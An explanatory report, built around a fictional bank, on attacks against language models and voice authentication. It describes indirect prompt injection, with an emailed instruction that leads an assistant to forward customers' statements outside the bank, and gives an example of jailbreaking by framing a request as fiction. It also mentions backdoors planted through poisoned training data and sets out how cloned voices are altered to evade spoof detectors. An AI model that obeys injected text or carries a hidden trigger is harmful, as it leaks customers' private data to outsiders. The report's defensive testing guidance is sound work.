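# Voice cloning, prompt injection and data poisoning: how language models are turned against security checks and private data

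## What can be attacked: the voice, the instructions, the training data and the model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some models produce speech in the same way. Criminals can use a model that generates speech to copy a person's voice from a recording, and a caller with that voice may get past a security check that relies on it. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, search files and process mail, and these models can also be attacked. An outsider can plant text for a model to read, slip material into its training data, or question it until it outputs private information.

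A fictional bank, Larkfield, has all of these problems. When customers phone, they speak a sentence, and software compares their voice with a recording from the day they signed up. Help desk staff reset lost passwords for customers and employees. The customer-service department uses an LLM-based assistant that reads customers' emails and account records and can send replies. Larkfield downloaded the underlying model, which its developer publishes for anyone to use, and trained it a little further on the bank's old correspondence.

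### How the assistant works

An LLM reads and writes tokens. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one; in a speech model, it is a short slice of encoded sound. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). For example, after "Your card will arrive in three working", the model might give "days" 97% and "weeks" 1% (the figures are invented), and spread the rest over the other tokens in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating these steps until the whole reply is written.

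A language model usually chooses its output partly by chance, so the same request can give different results on different days. The software developer Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that telling a model to ignore hostile text may therefore work, but nobody can be confident that it will work every time.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer feeds in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and changes the weights step by step to make the token that actually came next more probable. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens of training text. No team of people can read that much text to check for tampering.

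According to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a model that has only been pretrained has no particular skill at answering questions or following instructions. Developers add that skill by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and better chosen set of examples. In the typical sequence described by NIST, people first write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of answers. A second model learns from these comparisons to score new answers, and a last round of training rewards answers that score well. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from these later stages. Larkfield's extra training on its own letters is also fine-tuning.

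Once the assistant is in use, its weights normally stay the same, but the contents of its context window change from task to task. The context window is the single sequence of tokens that the model reads at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the body of text used in training. At Larkfield, the window begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the assistant to be polite and never to quote a full card number. The employee's request and any material the task needs come next.

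Private data can therefore sit in two places, the context window and the model's weights, and a defender has to consider them separately. An account record that the assistant looks up stays in the context window for only one task. A letter in the fine-tuning set alters the weights, and in some cases the model memorises it, which means that someone can recover its wording from the model even after the bank deletes the letter from its archive.

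Material gets into the context window in several ways. In retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies them in. An email about an overdraft fee, for example, brings in the current fee schedule and the customer's earlier messages. Material also gets in through tools. The developer gives the model a list of tools it may use, such as an account lookup or an outgoing mailbox. To use one, the model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the window, and the model runs again with the result included. A model that works in this loop is called an agent. The model only writes tokens, while the software around it opens the records and sends the mail, so that software is a natural place for the bank to set limits.

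A language model receives all of this material as one sequence. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands apart from the values that users type in, so the database cannot mistake a customer's surname for a command to delete a table. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no such separation to enforce, because under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". The system prompt, the employee's request and a stranger's email all influence the prediction through the same channel. Training can make a model favour the system prompt over the email, but does not guarantee that it always will.

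### What a voice proves

Larkfield's telephone check is separate from the assistant. It is a form of authentication, the process by which people show that they hold an account. NIST recognises three kinds of evidence: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a bank card or a registered phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint, a face or a voice.

Unlike a password, a voice is not secret, and a customer cannot replace it after a theft. People expose their voices in voicemail greetings, conference talks, family videos and every call they make to a stranger. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets" and that others can often obtain them online or without consent. Some systems can cancel a stored voiceprint and issue a different one from the same speaker. This helps if a thief has stolen the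 bank's database, but not if the thief has a recording, because the new voiceprint must still match the same voice.

Software also can't check a voice for an exact match, as it does a password, because a voice never sounds exactly the same twice. Instead, it computes how similar two samples are and accepts any caller above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine customers. NIST requires biometric systems to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, but this limit covers only "zero-effort" attempts, in which the impostor doesn't try to imitate the customer. A system could meet it and still accept a good clone every time. NIST warns that this error rate doesn't account for active impersonation, and the same guidelines forbid voice comparison altogether.

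Help desks often have no software that checks a caller's voice. An employee who recognises a manager on the phone makes the same comparison by ear, without a set threshold or a measured error rate.

### The model as weapon and the model as target

When a criminal phones Larkfield with a cloned voice, the language model is the criminal's tool. It runs on the criminal's computer or on a rented service, and the bank cannot control how it behaves. The same is true of automated calls, in which one model listens, composes the replies and speaks them, so that a single fraudster can hold many conversations at once. A bank that has never bought an AI product is just as exposed. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about an international scientific assessment, reports that criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks and that underground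 markets sell ready-made tools that lower the skill an attack requires.

When somebody tampers with Larkfield's assistant, the model is the target. The bank has a lot of control here because it chose the model, the documents, the tools and the permissions, and it can change any of them.

The difference matters because standard checklists tend to cover only one side. The best known for language models comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, which published a new edition in August 2026. SC Media's list of its ten risks begins with prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning agents with more power than their task needs, and also includes poisoned data and weaknesses in the supply chain. All ten concern applications built on a model, so Larkfield could work through every one and still have a telephone line that gives callers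 access to accounts if they play a recording.

The order of that list reflects judgements of danger more than a count of losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time in a row, although recorded incidents are relatively few. The low count is weak evidence of safety, because when an assistant forwards a file on a stranger's instruction, the result looks like an ordinary sent email.

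An attacker can use one AI system to attack another. For example, the attacker could use a cloned voice to persuade the help desk to reset an employee's password, then use that employee's login to get into the assistant, its documents or the folder of letters for the next round of fine-tuning.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse the names of two attacks on a model in use. One is jailbreaking, in which the user knowingly works against the model's rules. For example, a Larkfield employee might get the assistant to write a fraudulent letter, which its developer has trained it to refuse, by presenting the request as a scene for a novel.

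Suppose a stranger emails the bank with an instruction to find recent account statements and send them to an outside address. An unsuspecting employee asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail. If the assistant follows the stranger's instruction, that is prompt injection. It is called indirect because the instruction arrived in content that the model was reading for its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a nearly identical case, in which an agent shares its user's bank statements, and traces the term to the idea of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. In David C's more modest example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

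Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, has objected for years to people confusing it with jailbreaking. In Willison's definition, injection requires an application that combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else, while jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety filters inside the model. A customer whose message overrides a public chatbot's system prompt has therefore also committed an injection, a "direct" one. The terms are still used inconsistently. NIST lists jailbreaking under "direct prompting attacks" but also describes an attacker who injects a jailbreak, so a report's count of "prompt attacks" may include either.

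For a defender, the useful distinction between a jailbreak and an injection is who gets hurt and whose permissions are used. A jailbreak gives users an answer that the rules would have denied them, while an injection lets an outsider use somebody else's access. A model can therefore be very hard to jailbreak and still be easy to hijack. Safety training teaches it to refuse requests for things like bomb recipes and malicious code, but an injected request to send a customer a statement looks like part of the assistant's normal work. A vendor's figures on jailbreaks don't show how well a model resists injection.

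### What an attacker must reach

Larkfield can be attacked at four points, and each asks something different of the attacker.

| Point of attack | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The voice | A recording of the person, and a phone line to the voice check or the help desk | Entry to an account, or an employee who acts on a false request |
| The instructions | Any text that the assistant will read, such as an email, a web page or a stored document | Influence over its answers and tools, with the access the bank has given it |
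| The training data | Pages, letters or ratings that will go into pretraining or fine-tuning | Behaviour built into the model, which may stay hidden until a chosen trigger appears (a backdoor) |
| The model | The ability to send it many queries, or access to its weights or its supplier | Memorised private text, a working imitation of the model, a model without its safety training, or an outage |

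NIST sorts attackers on generative AI in much the same way, by whether they can control training data, send queries, control the documents a model will read, or alter the model itself. The scheme doesn't cover voice cloning, because copying someone's voice requires none of these abilities.

Larkfield's design determines how hard each of these is. Only employees can type into the assistant, so an outsider cannot send it queries directly. But anyone can email the bank, and the assistant reads the email. Customers also wrote half of the correspondence in the fine-tuning set, so a patient attacker could have added text to it by writing to the bank as a customer, even though the set is stored on an internal server.

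Using a freely downloadable model makes it easier for attackers to prepare. NIST distinguishes attackers who know a system's inner workings, including its weights, from those who can only observe its outputs. Larkfield keeps its fine-tuned version private, but anyone can download the original model, which is closely related to the bank's assistant. An attacker can practise on it for as long as necessary without sending Larkfield any messages that it might notice.

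## Testing a voice check against cloned speech

Larkfield tuned its telephone check on callers speaking in their own voices. An impostor using a cloned voice is much harder to catch because of how language models learned to generate speech.

### From predicted text to a copied voice

Digital audio is a list of numbers, with thousands for every second of speech, and in the usual format each number can take any of 65,536 values. Predicting them one by one would be too slow. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, avoided this by using a codec, a program that compresses sound and can rebuild it. Their codec divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024, so ten seconds of speech become 750 rows of eight tokens. The first token in a row gives a rough description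 of the slice, and each later token adds finer detail by correcting some of the remaining error.

Their system, VALL-E, needs three seconds of someone's voice, a transcript of those three seconds and a new sentence to speak.

1. Software turns both texts into phonemes, the individual sounds of the language, and turns the recording into tokens.
2. A language model reads the phonemes and the first token of every slice in the recording. It then predicts the first token of the next slice, and the next, until the new sentence is finished.
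3. A companion model fills in the other seven tokens of each slice, again with the recording as its guide.
4. The codec turns the tokens back into sound.

Step 2 is ordinary next-token prediction. For each slice, the model computes P(cₜ | x, s, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁), where x is the phonemes, s is the sample's tokens and c₁, c₂, … are the new tokens. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of audiobook recordings by about 7,000 people. In those recordings, the person who starts a sentence also finishes it, so the most probable continuation of a voice is the same voice. The victim's voice is in the context window, so switching to another victim means loading another recording, and the model's weights don't change.

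Wang and colleagues tested how much the sample mattered by withholding it from the model in step 2. Similarity to the target speaker, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.585 to 0.236. With the sample, the clones also kept the echo of the room and the speaker's mood. In the main test, VALL-E scored 0.580, above the best earlier system (0.337) but below two real recordings of the same person (0.754).

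*VALL-E 2* (2024) reported speech on a par with human recordings, and by late 2026 some clones were scoring higher than real recordings on similarity to a speaker's voice. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, compared their system with a dozen others on more than 74,000 utterances, rating similarity to a sample of the speaker's voice from 0 to 100. On clean read speech in 35 languages, a second real recording of the speaker scored 70.7, while clones from OmniVoice scored 87.6 and those from VoxCPM2 scored 86.2. On everyday recordings, real speech scored slightly higher than the best clone, at 79.3 against 77.8.

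A cloned voice can match a recording of a customer better than the customer does, because the clone imitates that particular recording, while the customer speaks on another day and into another microphone. Similarity scores also overstate how well some systems clone a voice. ZONOS3-Mini's last training stages, for example, favoured speech that scored well on the same similarity model that was later used to grade it. A bank would also have a different recording of the customer from the one the thief copied. When Clark and colleagues tested an early version of their model, its clones scored 58.0 against the sample they imitated and 52.2 against another recording of the same speaker.

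The strongest system varies by test. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) compares systems on an older set of English and Chinese recordings and finds Seed-TTS ahead in both languages. For a defender, the ranking matters less than how easy the good systems are to get and run. Anyone can download ZONOS3-Mini, which generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone, starting within 0.8 seconds. An attacker who uses it needs no account with a voice-cloning company, so no such company can notice the abuse.

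A few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that the clone's similarity to the speaker drops sharply with samples under two seconds and stops improving at about four. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) gains from longer samples, with similarity rising from 0.56 with five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30. Background noise only 12 decibels quieter than the speech made that model skip 29–49% of the words. A clear voicemail greeting may therefore be more useful to a thief than a minute of video from a noisy party.

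ZONOS3-Mini has a second way of copying a voice, which gave closer copies than continuing the sample did. A separate network first reduces the sample to 192 numbers that describe the speaker, and the speech model uses those numbers to generate speech. A voice check compares the same kind of description.

### How software decides whose voice it is

Speaker verification begins with enrolment. The customer speaks, and a neural network converts the recording into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training has taught the network to give recordings of one person vectors that point in nearly the same direction, whatever the words. When somebody later calls and claims to be that customer, the network converts the new speech too, and the software compares the stored vector a with the new vector b. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

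cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, if the bank has stored (3, 4) and the caller's speech gives (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A caller whose speech gives (4, −3) scores 0. If the threshold is 0.5, the software accepts the first caller and rejects the second.

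A voice check's false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of genuine customers' attempts that it refuses. Moving the acceptance threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Researchers call the value at which the two rates are equal the equal error rate (EER). The EER is useful for comparing systems because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it applies only to the set of impostors used to measure it.

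Suppose scores at Larkfield follow bell curves. Genuine customers average 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Human impostors average 0.10 and clones average 0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. These figures are invented.

| Threshold | Human impostors accepted | Genuine customers rejected | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.60 | Fewer than 1 in a million | 11% | 50% |
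| 0.73 | Practically none | 65% | 10% |

With the threshold at 0.47, Larkfield's system is excellent by the usual standard. It meets NIST's limit of one false acceptance in 10,000 and rejects hardly any genuine customers. But it also accepts nine clones out of ten. Testing a million more human impostors would not reveal this, because their scores don't show how clones score. Raising the threshold enough to stop nine clones in ten would also turn away about two in three genuine customers, because the clones' scores overlap with theirs. With these curves, the equal error rate is about 0.04% against human impostors and 29% against clones.

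Real systems have shown much the same pattern. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) cites an experiment by Partila and colleagues in which one verifier's EER rose from 6.1% with human impostors to 32.6% with synthetic speech. The speech was generated with Tacotron 2, which is several generations old.

Vendors add a spoof detector, which checks for signs that a machine produced the speech, regardless of whose voice it is. Some also ask the caller to repeat a random phrase and use speech recognition to check the words. This stops a thief who can only play back a recording, but does little against a model that can speak any sentence within a second.

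### Journalists' tests on live services

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into an account at Lloyds Bank using a synthetic copy of his own voice. According to Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, he used about five minutes of himself reading aloud, a free account with the voice company ElevenLabs, and a date of birth, which the bank's system asked for before the voice check. The system rejected the cloned phrase "my voice is my password" several times, and Cox adjusted the generated speech until it passed. He could then see balances and a list of recent transactions. Lloyds replied that it knew of no fraud against its customers using a synthetic voice, that it was adding countermeasures, and that voice ID had cut telephone fraud significantly.

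A Guardian journalist did the same a few weeks later with Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments service. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 523* records that the journalist accessed their own account with a voice clone and their customer reference number. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* adds that the clone was made with a free tool from four minutes of audio, and that 3.8 million Centrelink customers were using voiceprints at the time. The words of the check were public, since Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* tells customers to enrol by repeating "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times.

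According to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*, the agency's website said the Centrelink system included liveness detection, which is meant to catch cloned speech. The supplier, Nuance, pointed to a claim of 86 to 99 percent accuracy in detecting synthetic voices. If 86 percent is the share of clones caught, about one in seven gets through. The reporter's test doesn't provide a success rate because, according to the same article, he disclosed neither the cloning tool nor the number of attempts.

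In 2024 the BBC's Shari Vahl tested the voice checks at Santander and Halifax with a clone that an expert had made from a radio interview. Both banks' systems accepted it. In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, Vahl describes playing the cloned phrase down the line through studio speakers at the office and later, also successfully, through an ordinary iPad at a kitchen table. Vahl had a large advantage, however, in calling from the phone registered to the account, and Santander's system announced that it had recognised the number. Vahl notes that a criminal taking the same route would need to steal the phone and keep it unlocked. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Halifax defended voice ID in almost the same words that Lloyds, which belongs to the same group, had used the year before.

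The voice alone opened none of these accounts. The testers also had a date of birth, a reference number or a registered phone, and each cloned their own voice from a recording they chose. A date of birth is easy to buy, unlike a registered phone, so the Lloyds result is the more worrying of the two British ones. Still, four services accepted a cloned voice, which refutes any vendor's claim that this can't happen. These tests don't show how often it happens, because journalists are unlikely to publish a story if every attempt fails.

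Older evidence points the other way. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested clones from two commercial services on phone assistants that respond to their owner's voice. None of the "instant" clones woke Siri or Bixby, and even with the strongest cloning method at least half the samples failed. The clones did better against a freely available verifier. A result on one product doesn't establish how well clones work against another, and these clones predate the improvements of the last three years.

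### Two controlled studies

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tried to defeat the whole chain of verifier, spoof detector and random phrase. They used 474 cloned samples imitating 48 people. The samples came from 13 generators in a public 2019 collection, and the researchers had picked them by ear for quality. They tested the samples on five verifiers, including Amazon's commercial Voice ID, and on 14 spoof detectors.

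On their own, the verifiers accepted between 60% and nearly 100% of the clones. The detectors let through only 2–4%, so they provided almost all of the protection. The researchers then altered the clones to disguise the traces by which detectors recognise machine speech, without knowing how any particular detector worked or trying the clones on it beforehand. The detectors accepted between 12% and 66% of these altered clones. The detector that held up best was designed to cope with telephone audio and noise.

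Banks usually allow several tries, so the study also estimated the chance of at least one success in n attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Within six attempts, the altered clones passed the full chain between 10% and 99% of the time, depending on the verifier and detector, compared with between 0% and 22% for unaltered clones.

Those six-attempt figures are calculations that assume the attempts are independent. If p is 10%, six independent attempts give the attacker a 47% chance of success. But the clone might always work for one customer in ten and never for the rest. Then p is still 10%, but the chance of success after six attempts is also only 10%. Kassis and Hengartner argue that an attacker can vary the generator and the source recordings between attempts, which is a fair point, but a real system probably lies somewhere between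 the two cases.

Their test over a real telephone connection is the most relevant to Larkfield. Phone networks remove the higher frequencies, and six of the 14 detectors no longer worked well enough to include. Seven of the remaining eight accepted 8–14% of the unaltered clones, several times more than over a clean connection. With the alterations, acceptance rates ranged from 6%, for the detector built for phone audio, to 57%. These figures cover only the detectors, so they are not rates of successful break-ins. Amazon's Voice ID had no spoof detector when the researchers tested it, but the company added one after they reported their results.

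Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested newer generators in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, and set the verifier to a strict threshold that would accept one human impostor in 10,000.

| Cloning system | Clones accepted | Average similarity |
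|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 (reads text aloud) | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS (reads text aloud) | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC (converts another person's speech) | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8 on this measure, so the clones' scores fall within that range or at its edge, much as in the Larkfield example. RVC did worst, but it lets the fraudster supply the timing and emotion while the software changes only whose voice it seems to be, an advantage the table doesn't measure.

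The abstract says that cloning can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems". The experiment doesn't support the word "commercial", because the verifier was ECAPA-TDNN, a well-known published design that the researchers trained themselves on a public collection of voices. A system supplied to a bank may perform better or worse. The cloning also used twenty minutes of speech, far more than the few seconds that the newest cloning systems need, so the study doesn't show how a clone made from a voicemail greeting would have fared.

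The results on spoof detection are more troubling. A strong detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.83% on clones of new speakers made by the same three systems that had supplied its training examples. On speech from eight generators that weren't in its training data, the EER was 24.84%. A bank couldn't use a check that turned away a quarter of its genuine callers, so it would choose a more lenient setting, and more than a quarter of the clones would pass. The second test had only 157 real and 169 synthetic utterances, and most of the synthetic ones came from systems that outsiders can't run, often from demonstrations. The true EER could easily be several points higher or lower, but the small sample can't explain a thirtyfold increase.

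Background noise also raised the EER, from 0.83% to 16.24% when the noise was 10 decibels below the speech. The EER fell to 2.55% once Hong and colleagues included noise in the training. A vendor can fix this weakness in advance because background noise is familiar, but it cannot train a detector on speech from generators that don't exist yet.

### Designing a fair test

To find out how well its own voice check performs, a bank has to test it with the same threshold and spoof detector settings it uses for customers. It needs volunteers who agree to have their voices cloned. Each volunteer should enrol over the phone, as a customer would. The clone should be made from a different recording, such as a talk or a voicemail greeting, because one made from the enrolment recording would score unrealistically high.

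The test calls have to go over real telephone lines, because the Waterloo experiment showed how differently detectors can behave on them. Hong and colleagues tried their detector on MP3 and OGG files, found almost no change, and took this as a sign that it would work in phone banking, but those formats are for music and downloads and have far higher quality than a phone call. Genuine customers should call on the same lines, including from trains and kitchens and with colds, because a bank could get a low acceptance rate for clones simply by rejecting everybody.

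The test should include several current generators, at least one of which the supplier has not used to train its detector. An average over generators is not enough, because an attacker can choose the one that the detector handles worst. In *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), one detector has an overall equal error rate (EER) of 3.60% on a standard collection, but the EER for individual attacks ranges from 0.48% to 7.74%. It varies much less with the level of audio compression, from 2.88% to 4.48%. The same detector has an EER of 0.03% on another collection, and a supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures.

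Testers also have to use the generators properly. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution in Professional Voice Actors* (2026) discloses that one of its cloning tools used unchecked automatic transcripts, although the tool depends on a transcript for good results. Careless clones make a voice check look safer than it is. *LJ-Spoof* (2026) points out that one generator can produce many versions of the same sentence when its user changes the settings, and that a detector that catches one version may miss another. Cox's first attempts at Lloyds failed, so a test that stopped there would have passed the bank's voice check.

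A test of a bank's voice check should allow as many attempts as the bank does, including attempts across separate calls and days if the counter resets. The tester should be free to change the clone after each refusal, which is called an adaptive attack. The results should include both the share of attempts that worked and the share of accounts broken into. Limits on attempts per account don't stop a thief who tries many accounts once each. If 1% of single attempts succeed, a thief with clones of 1,000 customers' voices gets into about ten accounts without triggering a lockout.

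Testers should break down the results by speaker. The 56.2% pass rate for GPT-SoVITS could mean that every speaker's clones pass about half the time, or that clones of roughly half the speakers nearly always pass and the rest nearly always fail. In the second case, a bank could move the vulnerable customers to another check if it knew who they were. The test should also include volunteers for each accent, age group and language that is rare in the training data.

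The number of speakers also limits what a good result can prove, however many clones are made of each one. If Larkfield clones 50 customers' voices and gets into none of their accounts, nearly 6% of its customers could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence. To get that figure below 1%, it would need about 300 volunteers and no break-ins.

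## Deciding whether a voice may still unlock an account

Once Larkfield knows how often clones get past its voice check, it has to decide what a matching voice should let a caller do. It can drop the check, keep it as one piece of evidence among several, or continue to let a matching voice unlock an account and add a spoof detector to catch clones.

One argument for dropping the voice check is that customers can't change their voices, and a check that works against today's voice generators may not work next year. But the bank would need something in its place. Voice checks replaced questions about a caller's date of birth, mother's maiden name or first pet. Relatives know the answers, genuine customers forget them, and thieves can buy them from stolen databases, so going back to these questions would let thieves into accounts without cloning a voice. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*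 bars services from prompting people to use such questions when they choose a password.

Voice checks also suit some customers well because they need no memory, eyesight or smartphone and work from a landline. They fail others, such as people who cannot speak or whose voice has changed through illness. NIST requires any service that uses biometrics to offer an alternative without them, so a bank that keeps the voice check still needs another way to verify customers, and a thief can ask to use that instead.

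A bank that keeps voice as "one signal among several" may require a caller to pass every check or only one of them. Suppose a thief's clone passes the voice check 90% of the time, and the thief can get past a separate check 2% of the time. The thief succeeds in 1.8% of attempts if the bank requires both checks, and in 90.2% if either is enough. The second check also has to be hard for the same thief to pass. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, the fraud adviser Jim Mortensen suggests combining voice with a PIN or a security question. The PIN is the better choice, because someone who has researched a customer well enough to find a recording may well have also found the answer to a security question, such as a pet's name.

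The safest form of this option is to add a check when the voice matches poorly, but never to remove one when it matches well. A thief then gains nothing from even a perfect clone, and the software still catches ordinary impostors, which it does well. But genuine customers no longer save time, which was much of the reason for buying the system.

### What spoof detectors respond to

The remaining option depends on the spoof detector. Most detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of real and generated speech. They produce a score, usually without explanation, and their developers don't choose which clues the networks use.

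In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) traced the scores of three detectors to particular moments in 100 recordings. The detectors had similar error rates but relied on different clues. One, AASIST, reacted mostly to the gaps in speech, and often classed unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. Another relied on individual sounds, especially "s". The third responded to abrupt cuts and to word endings without a natural echo. Natural breaths tended to push all three towards classing a voice as human, so a generator that imitates breathing well can fool them. Many of the fakes that Hong and colleagues' own detector missed also came from generators with natural rhythm and breathing.

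To confirm that AASIST depended on silence, Staněk and colleagues replaced most of its internal representation of each pause with that of an average genuine pause. They made this change inside the detector, so a caller could not do the same over the phone. With the threshold unchanged, the share of fakes AASIST accepted rose from 4% to 99.99%. The equal error rate (EER) rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, because calculating an EER means choosing a new threshold to suit the new scores. A bank has to set its threshold before a call comes in, so a detector with a low EER can still accept almost every fake.

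Phone calls are a particular problem because all three detectors gave high spoof scores to heavily compressed recordings of real people, including some at the low sampling rate of ordinary telephony. Combining the detectors lowered the best equal error rate only from 3.98% to 3.77%, probably because compression causes all three to make similar errors.

### How ASVspoof 5 scored detectors

ASVspoof is a series of public contests for spoof detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth, which drew more than 50 teams. The organisers used recordings of volunteers reading audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier contests used studio speech. Contributors generated the fakes and tuned them against stand-in detectors. The final test had about 139,000 real and 542,000 fake utterances, and none of its 16 kinds of attack appeared in the training data.

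Two well-known older designs, which the organisers ran for comparison, had EERs of 29% and 36%. The best EER was 8.61% among teams that used only the contest's training data, and 2.59% among teams that could also use other data and large pre-trained speech models. The organisers' later analysis, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (2026), reports that performance fell when attackers had altered the fakes to deceive detectors, and when neural codecs had compressed the audio.

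The contest's main measure was the cost of a detector's mistakes:

cost = β × (share of real speech flagged) + (share of fakes accepted)

β = (cost of one false alarm ÷ cost of one missed fake) × (1 − π) ÷ π

Here π is the expected share of fakes. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings were fake and that missing a fake was ten times as bad as a false alarm, so β = 0.1 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 1.9. They calculated the cost twice, once with the best threshold for each system, chosen using the correct answers, and once with a threshold fixed in advance.

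The winning system's error figure was 0.075 by the first method and 1.0 by the second, the same as for a detector that accepts everything. All its scores were between 0 and 1, above the fixed threshold of about −0.64, so every fake passed. This is easy to correct, but the rules only encouraged teams to put their scores on the right scale and didn't require it. Another team's two figures were almost identical, at 0.2975 and 0.2976. A bank should ask its supplier for error rates at the threshold the bank will use.

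### Results on unfamiliar speech

Other tests confirm that detectors do much worse on speech unlike their training data. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 real and fake clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. The 11 published detectors they tested all had equal error rates (EERs) between 40% and 50%, where 50% is no better than chance. One of those detectors had an EER of 0.15% on a standard collection from 2019. The researchers then retrained that detector's design on eight different collections, and the best version still had an EER of 27.65%.

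Social media clips are a harder test than a bank's calls in some ways, because platforms repeatedly compress them and the speakers use many languages. Language may not be the main difficulty, though. Hong and colleagues' detector, trained on Mandarin, had equal error rates of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two older English collections, far lower than its rates on the new generators. *VoxENES 2026* (2026), a test of eight detectors on recent speech generators, cautions against treating such results as a strict ranking, because the detectors were trained on different data.

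Detectors can err as badly on real speech from an unfamiliar source as on fakes from a new generator. In *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* (2026), neural detectors caught 94–100% of the fakes from four unfamiliar sources, but they also flagged as fake 9–28% of the genuine recordings from a collection they had not trained on. The paper's own, much smaller detector flagged only 1.6% of those recordings, but it caught 82.5% of the fakes from one generator.

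### Why most alarms are false

Suppose Larkfield receives 1,000,000 calls and 100 of them use clones. Its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of real callers, a lower error rate on real speech than most detectors had in that last test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real callers | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| All calls | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

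Only 95 of the 20,093 flagged calls, or 0.47%, are clones. The detector is still informative, because a flagged call is 47 times as likely to be a clone as the average call. But clones are so rare that even a flagged caller is almost certainly a customer. For half of the flagged calls to be clones, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine caller in 10,500.

If each alarm takes five minutes, staff would spend nearly 1,700 hours on them. That is work for roughly one full-time employee if the million calls arrive over a year, or about a dozen if they arrive in a month. An employee who handles ten alarms a working day would encounter a cloned voice about once a month. After weeks of apologising to genuine customers, that employee may well let the cloned voice through.

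Asking staff to listen more carefully doesn't solve this. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), people correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips and only 64.1% of genuine ones. If Larkfield's staff did equally well on the flagged calls, they would recognise 68 of the 95 clones but mistake about 7,200 genuine customers for clones. More than 99% of the callers they judged fake would be real. They might do worse, since voices that are hard for software to classify could also be hard for people.

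An alarm should therefore trigger another kind of check, such as a confirmation in the bank's app. It shouldn't lock the account, because that would shut out nearly 20,000 customers. The employee also shouldn't mention the alarm, since a thief could use that information to improve the clone.

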